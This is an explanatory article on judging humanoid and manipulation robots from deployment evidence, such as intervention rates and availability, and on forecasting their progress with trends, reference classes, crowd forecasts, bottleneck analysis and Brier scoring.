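A visitor can measure things that a company might leave out. In May 2026, a reporter from Understanding AI watched a robot made by the Chinese company Galbot take boxes off a shelf in a pharmaceutical warehouse, one at a time, and drop them into a chute for delivery workers. It took about 40 seconds per item, or 90 items an hour. Galbot says its newer installations are twice as fast. The robot also needs training for every new product, which the company says takes five minutes. The visit is good evidence that the robot does real work at a modest speed, but one visit cannot show how often it fails.

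BMW has published its own account of a ten-month pilot of Figure's previous humanoid, Figure 02, at its South Carolina factory. According to the summary in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. BMW also put up safety barriers and partitions and improved the factory's 5G coverage. A buyer would have to add the cost of such changes to the price of the robot.

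Agility's Digit has been in commercial use long enough to develop faults that a new robot would not have. After some time in the field, a few Digits began to fall over whenever they crouched, but worked normally once they stood up again. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told Understanding AI that a circuit board in the leg had flexed over time until crouching disconnected a cable. The problem appeared only after thousands of steps, so a demonstration with a new Digit would not have revealed it. Agility keeps its working robots in enclosures away from people, so a fall is less likely to injure anyone.

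Digit also has the clearest endorsement from a customer. The logistics company GXO began trials in 2023 and signed a multi-year commercial agreement in 2024. On 26 October 2026 it announced that it would bring Digit to two more American warehouses from early 2027, according to ekriti.gr's *Αυτό το ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ έχει ήδη μετακινήσει 100.000 κιβώτια*. By then the robots had moved more than 100,000 totes at a GXO site in Georgia, a figure that *Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (Shimel, 2026) attributes to Agility. The total is weak evidence of reliability without the number of robots, their hours and how often people had to help. GXO presumably knows all three, so its decision to expand is stronger evidence than the count. The decision does not prove that Digit is cheaper than a worker, because GXO may be paying partly to gain experience with humanoids.

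### Measuring a deployment

In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando proposes that researchers attach a short card of deployment evidence to their results. The card would report how often humans intervened, how much time they spent on teleoperation and how much effort it took to set the robot up. Researchers would write "not measured" where they had no data. Ando is especially concerned about labour that success rates leave out, such as an engineer repeatedly restarting the robot. Ando also treats safety and security as separate requirements, so a high success rate should not make up for failing either one.

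The *intervention rate* is the number of times a person has to help, divided by the hours of operation. A run with no interventions does not prove that the rate is zero. If interventions occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the run leaves plausible:

$$\lambda_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{T}$$

Dyna's 24 hours without help are therefore compatible with a robot that needs help every eight hours on average. To show that a robot needs help less than once a week in continuous work, a company would have to run it for about three weeks without helping it. This calculation assumes a constant failure rate, but wear makes the rate rise with age, as Agility's leg fault shows.

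The time needed to recover matters as much as the number of failures. The share of time for which a robot is available is

$$A=\frac{\text{time between failures}}{\text{time between failures}+\text{time to recover}}$$

A robot that stops after every four hours of work is available 98% of the time if a worker can restart it in five minutes. If an engineer takes two hours to arrive and repair it, availability falls to 67%.

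For robots with remote operators, the most useful number is how many minutes an operator spends on each hour of robot work. An operator who spends six minutes an hour on each robot can look after at most ten robots, and at thirty minutes the limit is two. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, with teleoperation in many unusual situations. Without knowing how many minutes the operators spent, a reader cannot tell how much labour the robots save.

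### Why a flawed robot may be enough

People who dismiss demonstrations have sometimes been wrong. Holson expected robots to take far longer to complete the household challenges than they did. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2024 that new technology rarely gets into a deployed robot within ten years of a laboratory demonstration, but Dyna announced its napkin run in April 2025 and had ten commercial clients for towel folding by February 2026. A laundry that applied the ten-year rule to the napkin video would have waited too long, though Brooks may still be right about the underlying methods, which are older than Dyna.

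Some weaknesses in older demonstrations have also shrunk quickly. Figure says the share of barcodes placed correctly rose from about 70% to 95% in around three months, and that Helix 2.5 needed half as much task-specific data as Helix 02. At an NVIDIA conference in March 2026, Generalist's robot put a phone into its box and took it out again. The company said it had only a few days to prepare and did no training in the exhibition hall. Several roboticists told Understanding AI that this was the most impressive demonstration there.

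A slow robot is also good enough for many jobs. At 60% of human speed, a folding robot that runs for 16 hours does as much as a person does in 9.6 hours, which is more than a normal shift. Shimel, citing the Financial Times, puts UBTech's Walker S2 humanoid at 30% to 50% of human productivity on selected tasks. At that rate, it would do 6 to 10 hours of human work in 20 hours, if charging and repairs leave it that much time.

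Strict scoring can make a robot look less useful than it is. Figure counted a tidying run as a failure if a single toy was left over. If the robot misses about 6% of toys and carries on with the rest, it leaves roughly one toy on the floor per run. Most parents would accept that but not a robot that breaks 6% of the glasses it puts away, so the success rate a robot needs depends on how bad its failures are.

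Teleoperation can be part of a worthwhile product. 1X is taking orders for its home robot NEO at $20,000. It says NEO will arrive with basic autonomy and that owners can schedule an expert to supervise it remotely during harder chores. If the chores get done, owners may not mind whether the robot or an expert was in control. Sales of NEO are therefore weak evidence for a forecast about autonomy unless 1X also reports how long its experts spent helping.

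## Putting dates and probabilities on robot progress

A laundry that may need new equipment in 2028 has to guess now what folding robots will be able to do by then. Forecasters have four main ways to estimate a date from today's evidence.

| Method | What goes in | How the date comes out | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend | Repeated measurements on one scale | Fit a growth rate and run it forward | The tasks change, or the curve flattens |
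| Reference class | Past technologies at a similar stage | Count how often and how fast they succeeded, then adjust | The forecaster picks the class that gives the expected answer |
| Experts or crowds | Many people's probabilities on one question | Combine them, often by taking the median | People share the same information and the same mistakes |
| Bottlenecks | A list of everything the outcome requires | Estimate when each item will be available and take the latest | The list names the wrong bottleneck, or somebody finds a way round it |

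### Extending a measured trend

If a quantity doubles every d months, the time it needs to grow from its present value $M_0$ to a target M is

$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{M}{M_0}$$

In July 2025, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared growth rates across several fields. It uses the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that a system completes in half of its attempts. In software, mathematics and science questions, the horizon was doubling every two to six months. For Tesla's self-driving software, it doubled about every 20 months. A tenfold increase takes 13 months at four months per doubling and five and a half years at 20.

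Driving software is the closest thing to a robot policy in the comparison. METR also lists data for RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, but gives no growth rate for it.

For driving, METR started from the average time k between moments when the driver had to take over. If takeovers happen at a constant rate, the chance of driving for a time t without one is $e^{-t/k}$, which equals 50% when t is k ln 2. A 50% success rate is far below what a passenger would accept. A car that completes half of its one-hour drives without help can complete 99% of drives only if they last 52 seconds or less. To complete 99% of one-hour drives, it would have to go 69 times as long between takeovers, which would take about six more doublings, or ten years at Tesla's rate.

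The Tesla figures come from surveys and tracking apps, and drivers may use the software mainly where they know it works. METR thinks Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, is probably far ahead of Tesla. The 20-month figure therefore describes one company's product and may not hold for other machines. METR (2026) updated its main software series in January and noted that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks.

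### Sprinting and grasping

A data series is safe to extrapolate only if it is long and measures the same thing throughout. Series on robot progress are usually too short or change what they measure. PhAIL, for example, changed its headline measure twice in eight months.

The robot record for the 100 metres looks like an exception. In 2022 the two-legged robot Cassie ran the distance in 24.73 seconds, according to The Verge's *Bipedal robot sets 100 meter record*. On 25 August 2026 a Chinese humanoid ran it in 8.86 seconds in Beijing. CNA's *Chinese humanoid robot sets new 100m sprint record at Beijing Games* adds that the previous robot record, 9.39 seconds, was three days old. Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58 seconds. Another four years at the same proportional rate would cut the robot record to about 3.2 seconds, an average of 113 kilometres an hour, so progress will probably slow before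 then.

The two runs are also not quite comparable. Cassie started and stopped on its feet, which its developers said was harder than running. The 2026 robot stopped by hitting a padded barrier and then fell over.

Popa (2026) reports in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* that robot builders consider sprinting the easy part of the problem. A sprinting robot has a flat track, nothing to pick up, and needs only one good run to set a record, while a robot that loads dishwashers has to succeed nearly every time.

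The same divide appears in a test that the firm Artificial Analysis released in November 2026. Nine general AI models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong writes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine got full marks for walking around a warehouse without moving the packages. But none got any laundry into the washing machine, and they put only five dishes in the rack in 90 trials.

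These results show that robots are poor at manipulation, but that doesn't mean they are improving slowly. The best evidence on their rate of improvement comes from general models that control real robot arms.

### A manipulation score that doubles every 54 days

In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave nine general AI models control of the same two-armed robot. Each model attempted six tasks, such as stacking bowls or putting the cap on a pen, with 20 trials per task and at most 40 actions per trial. Scores include partial credit. For example, a model gets 25% for each of three objects it puts in a safe and the last 25% for closing the lid.

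Among models released between July and October 2026, the record score doubled every 53.9 days, with a 95% interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, averaged 48.4%. The highest speed rose from 12.4 to 54.4 completed subtasks an hour, and the lowest cost fell from $2.36 to $0.38 per subtask. But the fastest model, a version of GPT-6 Astra, cost $4.51 per subtask, and the cheapest took over four minutes for each one.

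The robot, tasks and rules stayed the same throughout this series, but it covers only four months. The score cannot keep doubling every 53.9 days for long, because it would reach 100% about eight weeks after Argon's release. A forecaster could instead assume that the *odds* (the score divided by its distance from 100%) double at that rate. The score would then take about six months to reach 90% and a year to reach 99%. Four months of records are not enough to choose between this curve and a much slower one.

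The interval covers random variation in the trials but not every other source of error. GPT-6 Astra graded the footage and was also one of the models tested. A model kept its credit for a subtask even if it later undid the work. Argon counts as a record-setter because it beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 0.13 points. When resampling removes that lead, the doubling time falls to around 42 days.

The software between the model and the robot can matter as much as the model. In Leet and colleagues' test, the models stood one bottle upright in 6 of 180 trials and never stood up two. Laurente-Ticong reports a separate experiment by the same organisation, Robocurve, in which Astra stood up three bottles in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls and in all 10 with improved ones. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average cost from $164.34 to $12.72, without any change to the model. A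 trend line based on model release dates would not capture this kind of improvement.

### Self-driving cars as a reference class

The second method starts from what happened to similar technologies. Self-driving cars are the usual comparison for robots because they too had impressive demonstrations, large investments and confident executives.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a list of twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had deadlines of 2025 or earlier. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts none of the eighteen as fulfilled, even after its deadline.

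A simple way to turn such a record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. After s successes in n cases, the estimate for the next case is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

With no successes in eighteen, this gives 5%. However, the executives were all forecasting the same technology at about the same time, so when one was wrong, the others were likely to be wrong too. If their failures together count as only one independent failure, the estimate is 33%. The self-driving record is therefore a reason to be sceptical of an executive's date for household robots, but it cannot alone justify near-certainty that the date is wrong.

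The record also depends on strict grading. By August 2025, Waymo had roughly 1,800 cars in five American cities, according to estimates that Brooks cites. Brooks does not count the service as fully driverless because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. This help can fail for a whole fleet at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights, but some sent a confirmation request to remote staff first. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Household robots that share remote helpers could have the same problem, and an average intervention rate would not show it.

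Brooks's ten-year rule for the lag between laboratory and deployment is another reference class, covering a wider range of cases. Dyna's folding robots reached customers much sooner, perhaps because their mistakes do little harm compared with those of self-driving cars, which can kill people. For the laundry's decision, other machines whose mistakes do little harm are a better reference class than cars. Brooks also admits he didn't foresee how fast SpaceX would scale up its Falcon 9 rocket, whose launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, so even complex hardware is sometimes deployed quickly.

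### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published a set of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them every year since. Most give a "no earlier than" year, and some also give a "by" year. Others are marked "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050. Brooks never edits the original wording, so the scorecard is more trustworthy than most forecasters' accounts of their own records.

A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the given date, so it remains correct if the event never happens. Brooks sometimes applies a stricter standard, as with the prediction that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share is still far below that, so the prediction is safe, yet Brooks calls it much too optimistic. Brooks seems to treat the year partly as an estimate of when the event will happen. A probability for each year would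 have removed the ambiguity.

In 2025, Brooks added the grade "hemming and hawing" for unclear cases, where an event seems to have happened early but differs from what people expected, mostly because of undisclosed human help. The main example is a driverless taxi service that picks people up and drops them off anywhere in part of a major city. Brooks expected this no earlier than 2032, but Waymo had something very similar in San Francisco in 2024. Another grader might have marked the prediction wrong, since its wording does not mention remote help.

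Few forecasters have as much experience in robotics as Brooks. Brooks's former company, Rethink Robotics, delivered thousands of robots to factories between 2012 and 2018, and one of those robots had worked for 35,236 hours before it shut down in late 2025. But Brooks wrote in the January 2026 scorecard that the robots of many humanoid companies had not demonstrated any practical work. That was too sweeping a description of the field, because Agility's Digit had been under a commercial contract with GXO since 2024.

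Brooks's main forecast for the next decade is that dexterity in deployed robots will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". It fits the ten-year rule, under which a hand that first works in a laboratory in 2026 would reach customers around 2036. Brooks argues that companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing from it. The forecast will be hard to grade because Brooks adds that dexterity could improve markedly and still be pathetic. It could also be right and matter little to a buyer, since Physical Intelligence's robots did ten of Holson's household tasks with simple grippers.

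### Asking experts and crowds

The third method is to give many people the same written question and combine their probabilities. Suppose three forecasters give a robot milestone 2%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 21%, the median is 10%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 12%. When people disagree this much, the choice of rule can double the answer, so a report of a crowd forecast should include the spread as well as the combined figure.

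Epoch AI and the forecasting site Metaculus released a set of robotics questions in April 2026 that are more useful to forecasters than the loosely worded question about a $20,000 robot. Even a large crowd's forecast can be out of date. In November 2026, a single release more than doubled the best score by a general AI model on RoboDojo's simulated tasks, and probabilities entered in October and never revised would not have accounted for it.

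Experts often have something to sell, but this does not always make them optimistic. Brooks quotes a Wall Street Journal report from December 2025 in which founders of humanoid companies try to lower expectations. Brooks also mentions that the head of another humanoid company expects the robots to be in 10% of American households by 2030. A journalist who quoted only that forecast would represent expert opinion poorly.

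### Finding what will run out first

The household forecast is a good test of the fourth method because low production alone could make it fail. The United States has about 130 million households, so putting a humanoid in 10% of them would take 13 million robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. They estimate that production has recently doubled every six months, but consider this pace anomalous because the numbers are small and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Even if that pace continued, total production from 2025 through 2029 would be only about 5.5 million.

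Parts impose a tighter limit. If a robot needs $n_i$ units of part i and the world makes $S_i$ of them a year, production cannot exceed

$$N=\min_i\frac{S_i}{n_i}$$

For humanoids, the scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year and a humanoid needs six, so there are enough for about 500,000 robots. The limit is the same for another type, because the world makes 2 million a year and a humanoid needs four. These figures assume that robot makers get the entire supply and that the robots have fairly simple hands. Denain and Rivière warn that very dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot.

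Supply takes time to grow because building a new factory takes at least six to nine months in China and more than two years in most Western countries. Denain and Rivière consider a scenario in which demand for humanoids surges at the end of 2027. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. When they instead applied growth rates from past surges, such as weapons production in the Second World War, they got 10 to 30 million. The gap between the two methods' results suggests how uncertain these forecasts are.

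None of this limits laundry-folding robots much, because they need two arms and no legs, and factories already make about 570,000 robot arms a year.

Data and computing power are harder to model. According to Epoch AI, the largest manipulation models typically train with about 1% of the computing power that leading AI models in other fields use, so computing power does not seem to be limiting them, but data may be. If each step towards generality takes ten times as much data, as Holson suspects, a company that doubles its data every year would take a little over three years per step.

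A forecast based on a bottleneck fails if the forecaster picks the wrong bottleneck. The annual State of AI report predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off as companies struggled to find a product that customers wanted. Instead, investment rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* explains that investors were willing to fund the possibility of a general-purpose robot long before there was evidence of demand. The report's doubts about products may still prove right, but they were the wrong basis for forecasting investment.

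### Could general AI models break the trends?

All four methods could underestimate how fast robots will improve if progress starts to come from a different source. Until recently, robot policies gained little from new releases of leading AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) explains that policies use language models mainly to understand instructions and recognise objects, which small, older models already do well enough.

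The essay, published in full in the newsletter ameliakmichael, argues that this could change suddenly by either of two routes. A leading model could control the robot itself, perhaps by calling a specialised policy for fast movements. It could also help researchers train better policies by building more realistic simulators, recovering robot actions from existing video or inventing new training methods. Neither route would necessarily need much new robot data, so a forecast based on slow data collection could predict the change far too late.

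Isola (2026) adds in *Robot-Use Agents* that a model in the cloud could operate many kinds of existing robot without new hardware. Abilities could then spread through a software update, whereas today engineers adapt a policy to each type of robot.

The strongest evidence for the first route comes from RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% of attempts, compared with 19.34% for the best of 40 specialised policies and 0.88% for the older GPT-5.5, according to *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 two months later. It reached 64.9% on RoboDojo's score, which gives partial credit, compared with 29.8% for Astra and 27.6% for the previous Fable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Extending the trend for specialised policies would not have predicted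 these results.

General models also help with long tasks. *LADDER* (2026), a simulated benchmark, tests robots on moving up to ten objects in sequence. Astra, using ready-made movement commands, completed about 62% of the tasks. Specialised policies completed about 25%, even when another AI model broke each task into steps for them.

The evidence against a sudden break comes mostly from precision, speed and real hardware. On RoboDojo's precision tasks, Astra succeeded 4% of the time and the best specialised policy 16.75%. Simulators such as LADDER's pause while the model thinks, so they don't test its speed. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, while the models tested could produce one every few seconds. Leet and colleagues report that the team that tested Astra on RoboDojo also tried it on real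 arms, but stopped after 33 trials because Astra's commands kept damaging the hardware.

There is less evidence for the second route. The essay's author concedes that coding agents had not yet dramatically accelerated robotics, and that training may require more real-world data. Specialised policies might also become good enough first.

The November result justifies earlier dates for slow tasks that depend on understanding a scene, such as sorting laundry by owner. It is much weaker evidence for earlier dates on tasks like plugging in cables or catching a falling cup, and a single date for all robot tasks would hide this difference.

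### Scoring forecasts

Forecasters can find out whether their probabilities are any good by computing a *Brier score*. For N questions, it is the average squared difference between the forecast $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

A perfect Brier score is 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The score rewards honest forecasts because a forecaster who believes the probability is p but reports f has an expected score of $p(1-f)^2+(1-p)f^2$, which is lowest when f equals p.

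Take two invented forecasters and three questions, with invented outcomes.

| Question | Optimist | Sceptic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a robot put on a duvet cover under Holson's rules by 30 June 2027? | 80% | 30% | Yes |
| Will a robot pass the twenty-home household trial by the end of 2027? | 30% | 2% | No |
| Will a general model average 90% on Leet and colleagues' six tasks by the end of 2027? | 90% | 50% | Yes |
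| **Brier score** | **0.047** | **0.247** | |

The optimist's score is the average of 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01. The sceptic does barely better than somebody who always answers 50%. If no robot had managed the duvet cover, the optimist would have scored 0.247 and the sceptic 0.113. Because one result can reverse the ranking, a useful track record needs dozens of questions, preferably about different companies and tasks.

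Brooks's predictions can't be given a Brier score because they don't include probabilities. When he wrote "no earlier than 2032", Brooks might have meant that the event had a 1%, 10% or 30% chance of happening before 2032.

### Splitting a milestone and updating on a demonstration

A complicated milestone is easier to estimate in steps. Figure's robot completed 40% of its attempts to tidy a living room in unfamiliar homes. Suppose the question is whether, by the end of 2027, a company will publish a test in at least twenty unfamiliar homes in which its robot completes 90% of such attempts. A forecaster might reason as follows:

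1. A company publishes a test of this kind: 70%.
2. If so, its robot completes 90% of attempts in homes where it has trained: 50%.
3. If both are true, it also does so in unfamiliar homes: 50%.

The product is 17.5%. Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened, because the steps may depend on each other. *LADDER* reports that specialised policies moved one object successfully 85.4% of the time. If two moves were independent, both would succeed 73% of the time, but the actual figure was 26.9%.

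Splitting can also make a milestone look too unlikely, because forecasters can easily overlook other ways of reaching it. If the forecaster considered only specialised policies, and thinks a general model has a separate 5% chance of meeting the milestone, the total rises to about 22%.

Now the company releases an uncut video of its robot tidying a room perfectly in a home where it has trained. Bayes' rule gives the new odds for step 2:

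$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{step 2 is true})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{step 2 is false})}$$

If the company could have filmed five attempts and chosen the best, a robot that succeeds 90% of the time would almost certainly produce such a video, but a robot that succeeds only 40% of the time would still have a 92% chance of producing one. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.08, which raises the probability of step 2 from 50% to 52% and the forecast for the milestone from 17.5% to 18%.

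Suppose instead that the company announces twenty attempts in advance and all of them succeed. A robot with a 90% success rate would succeed in all twenty 12% of the time, and one with an 80% rate about 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 10.5, even though an 80% rate is a fairly strong alternative, and the probability of step 2 rises to 91%. The forecast for the milestone still rises only to 32%, because twenty successes in familiar homes are weak evidence about performance in unfamiliar ones.
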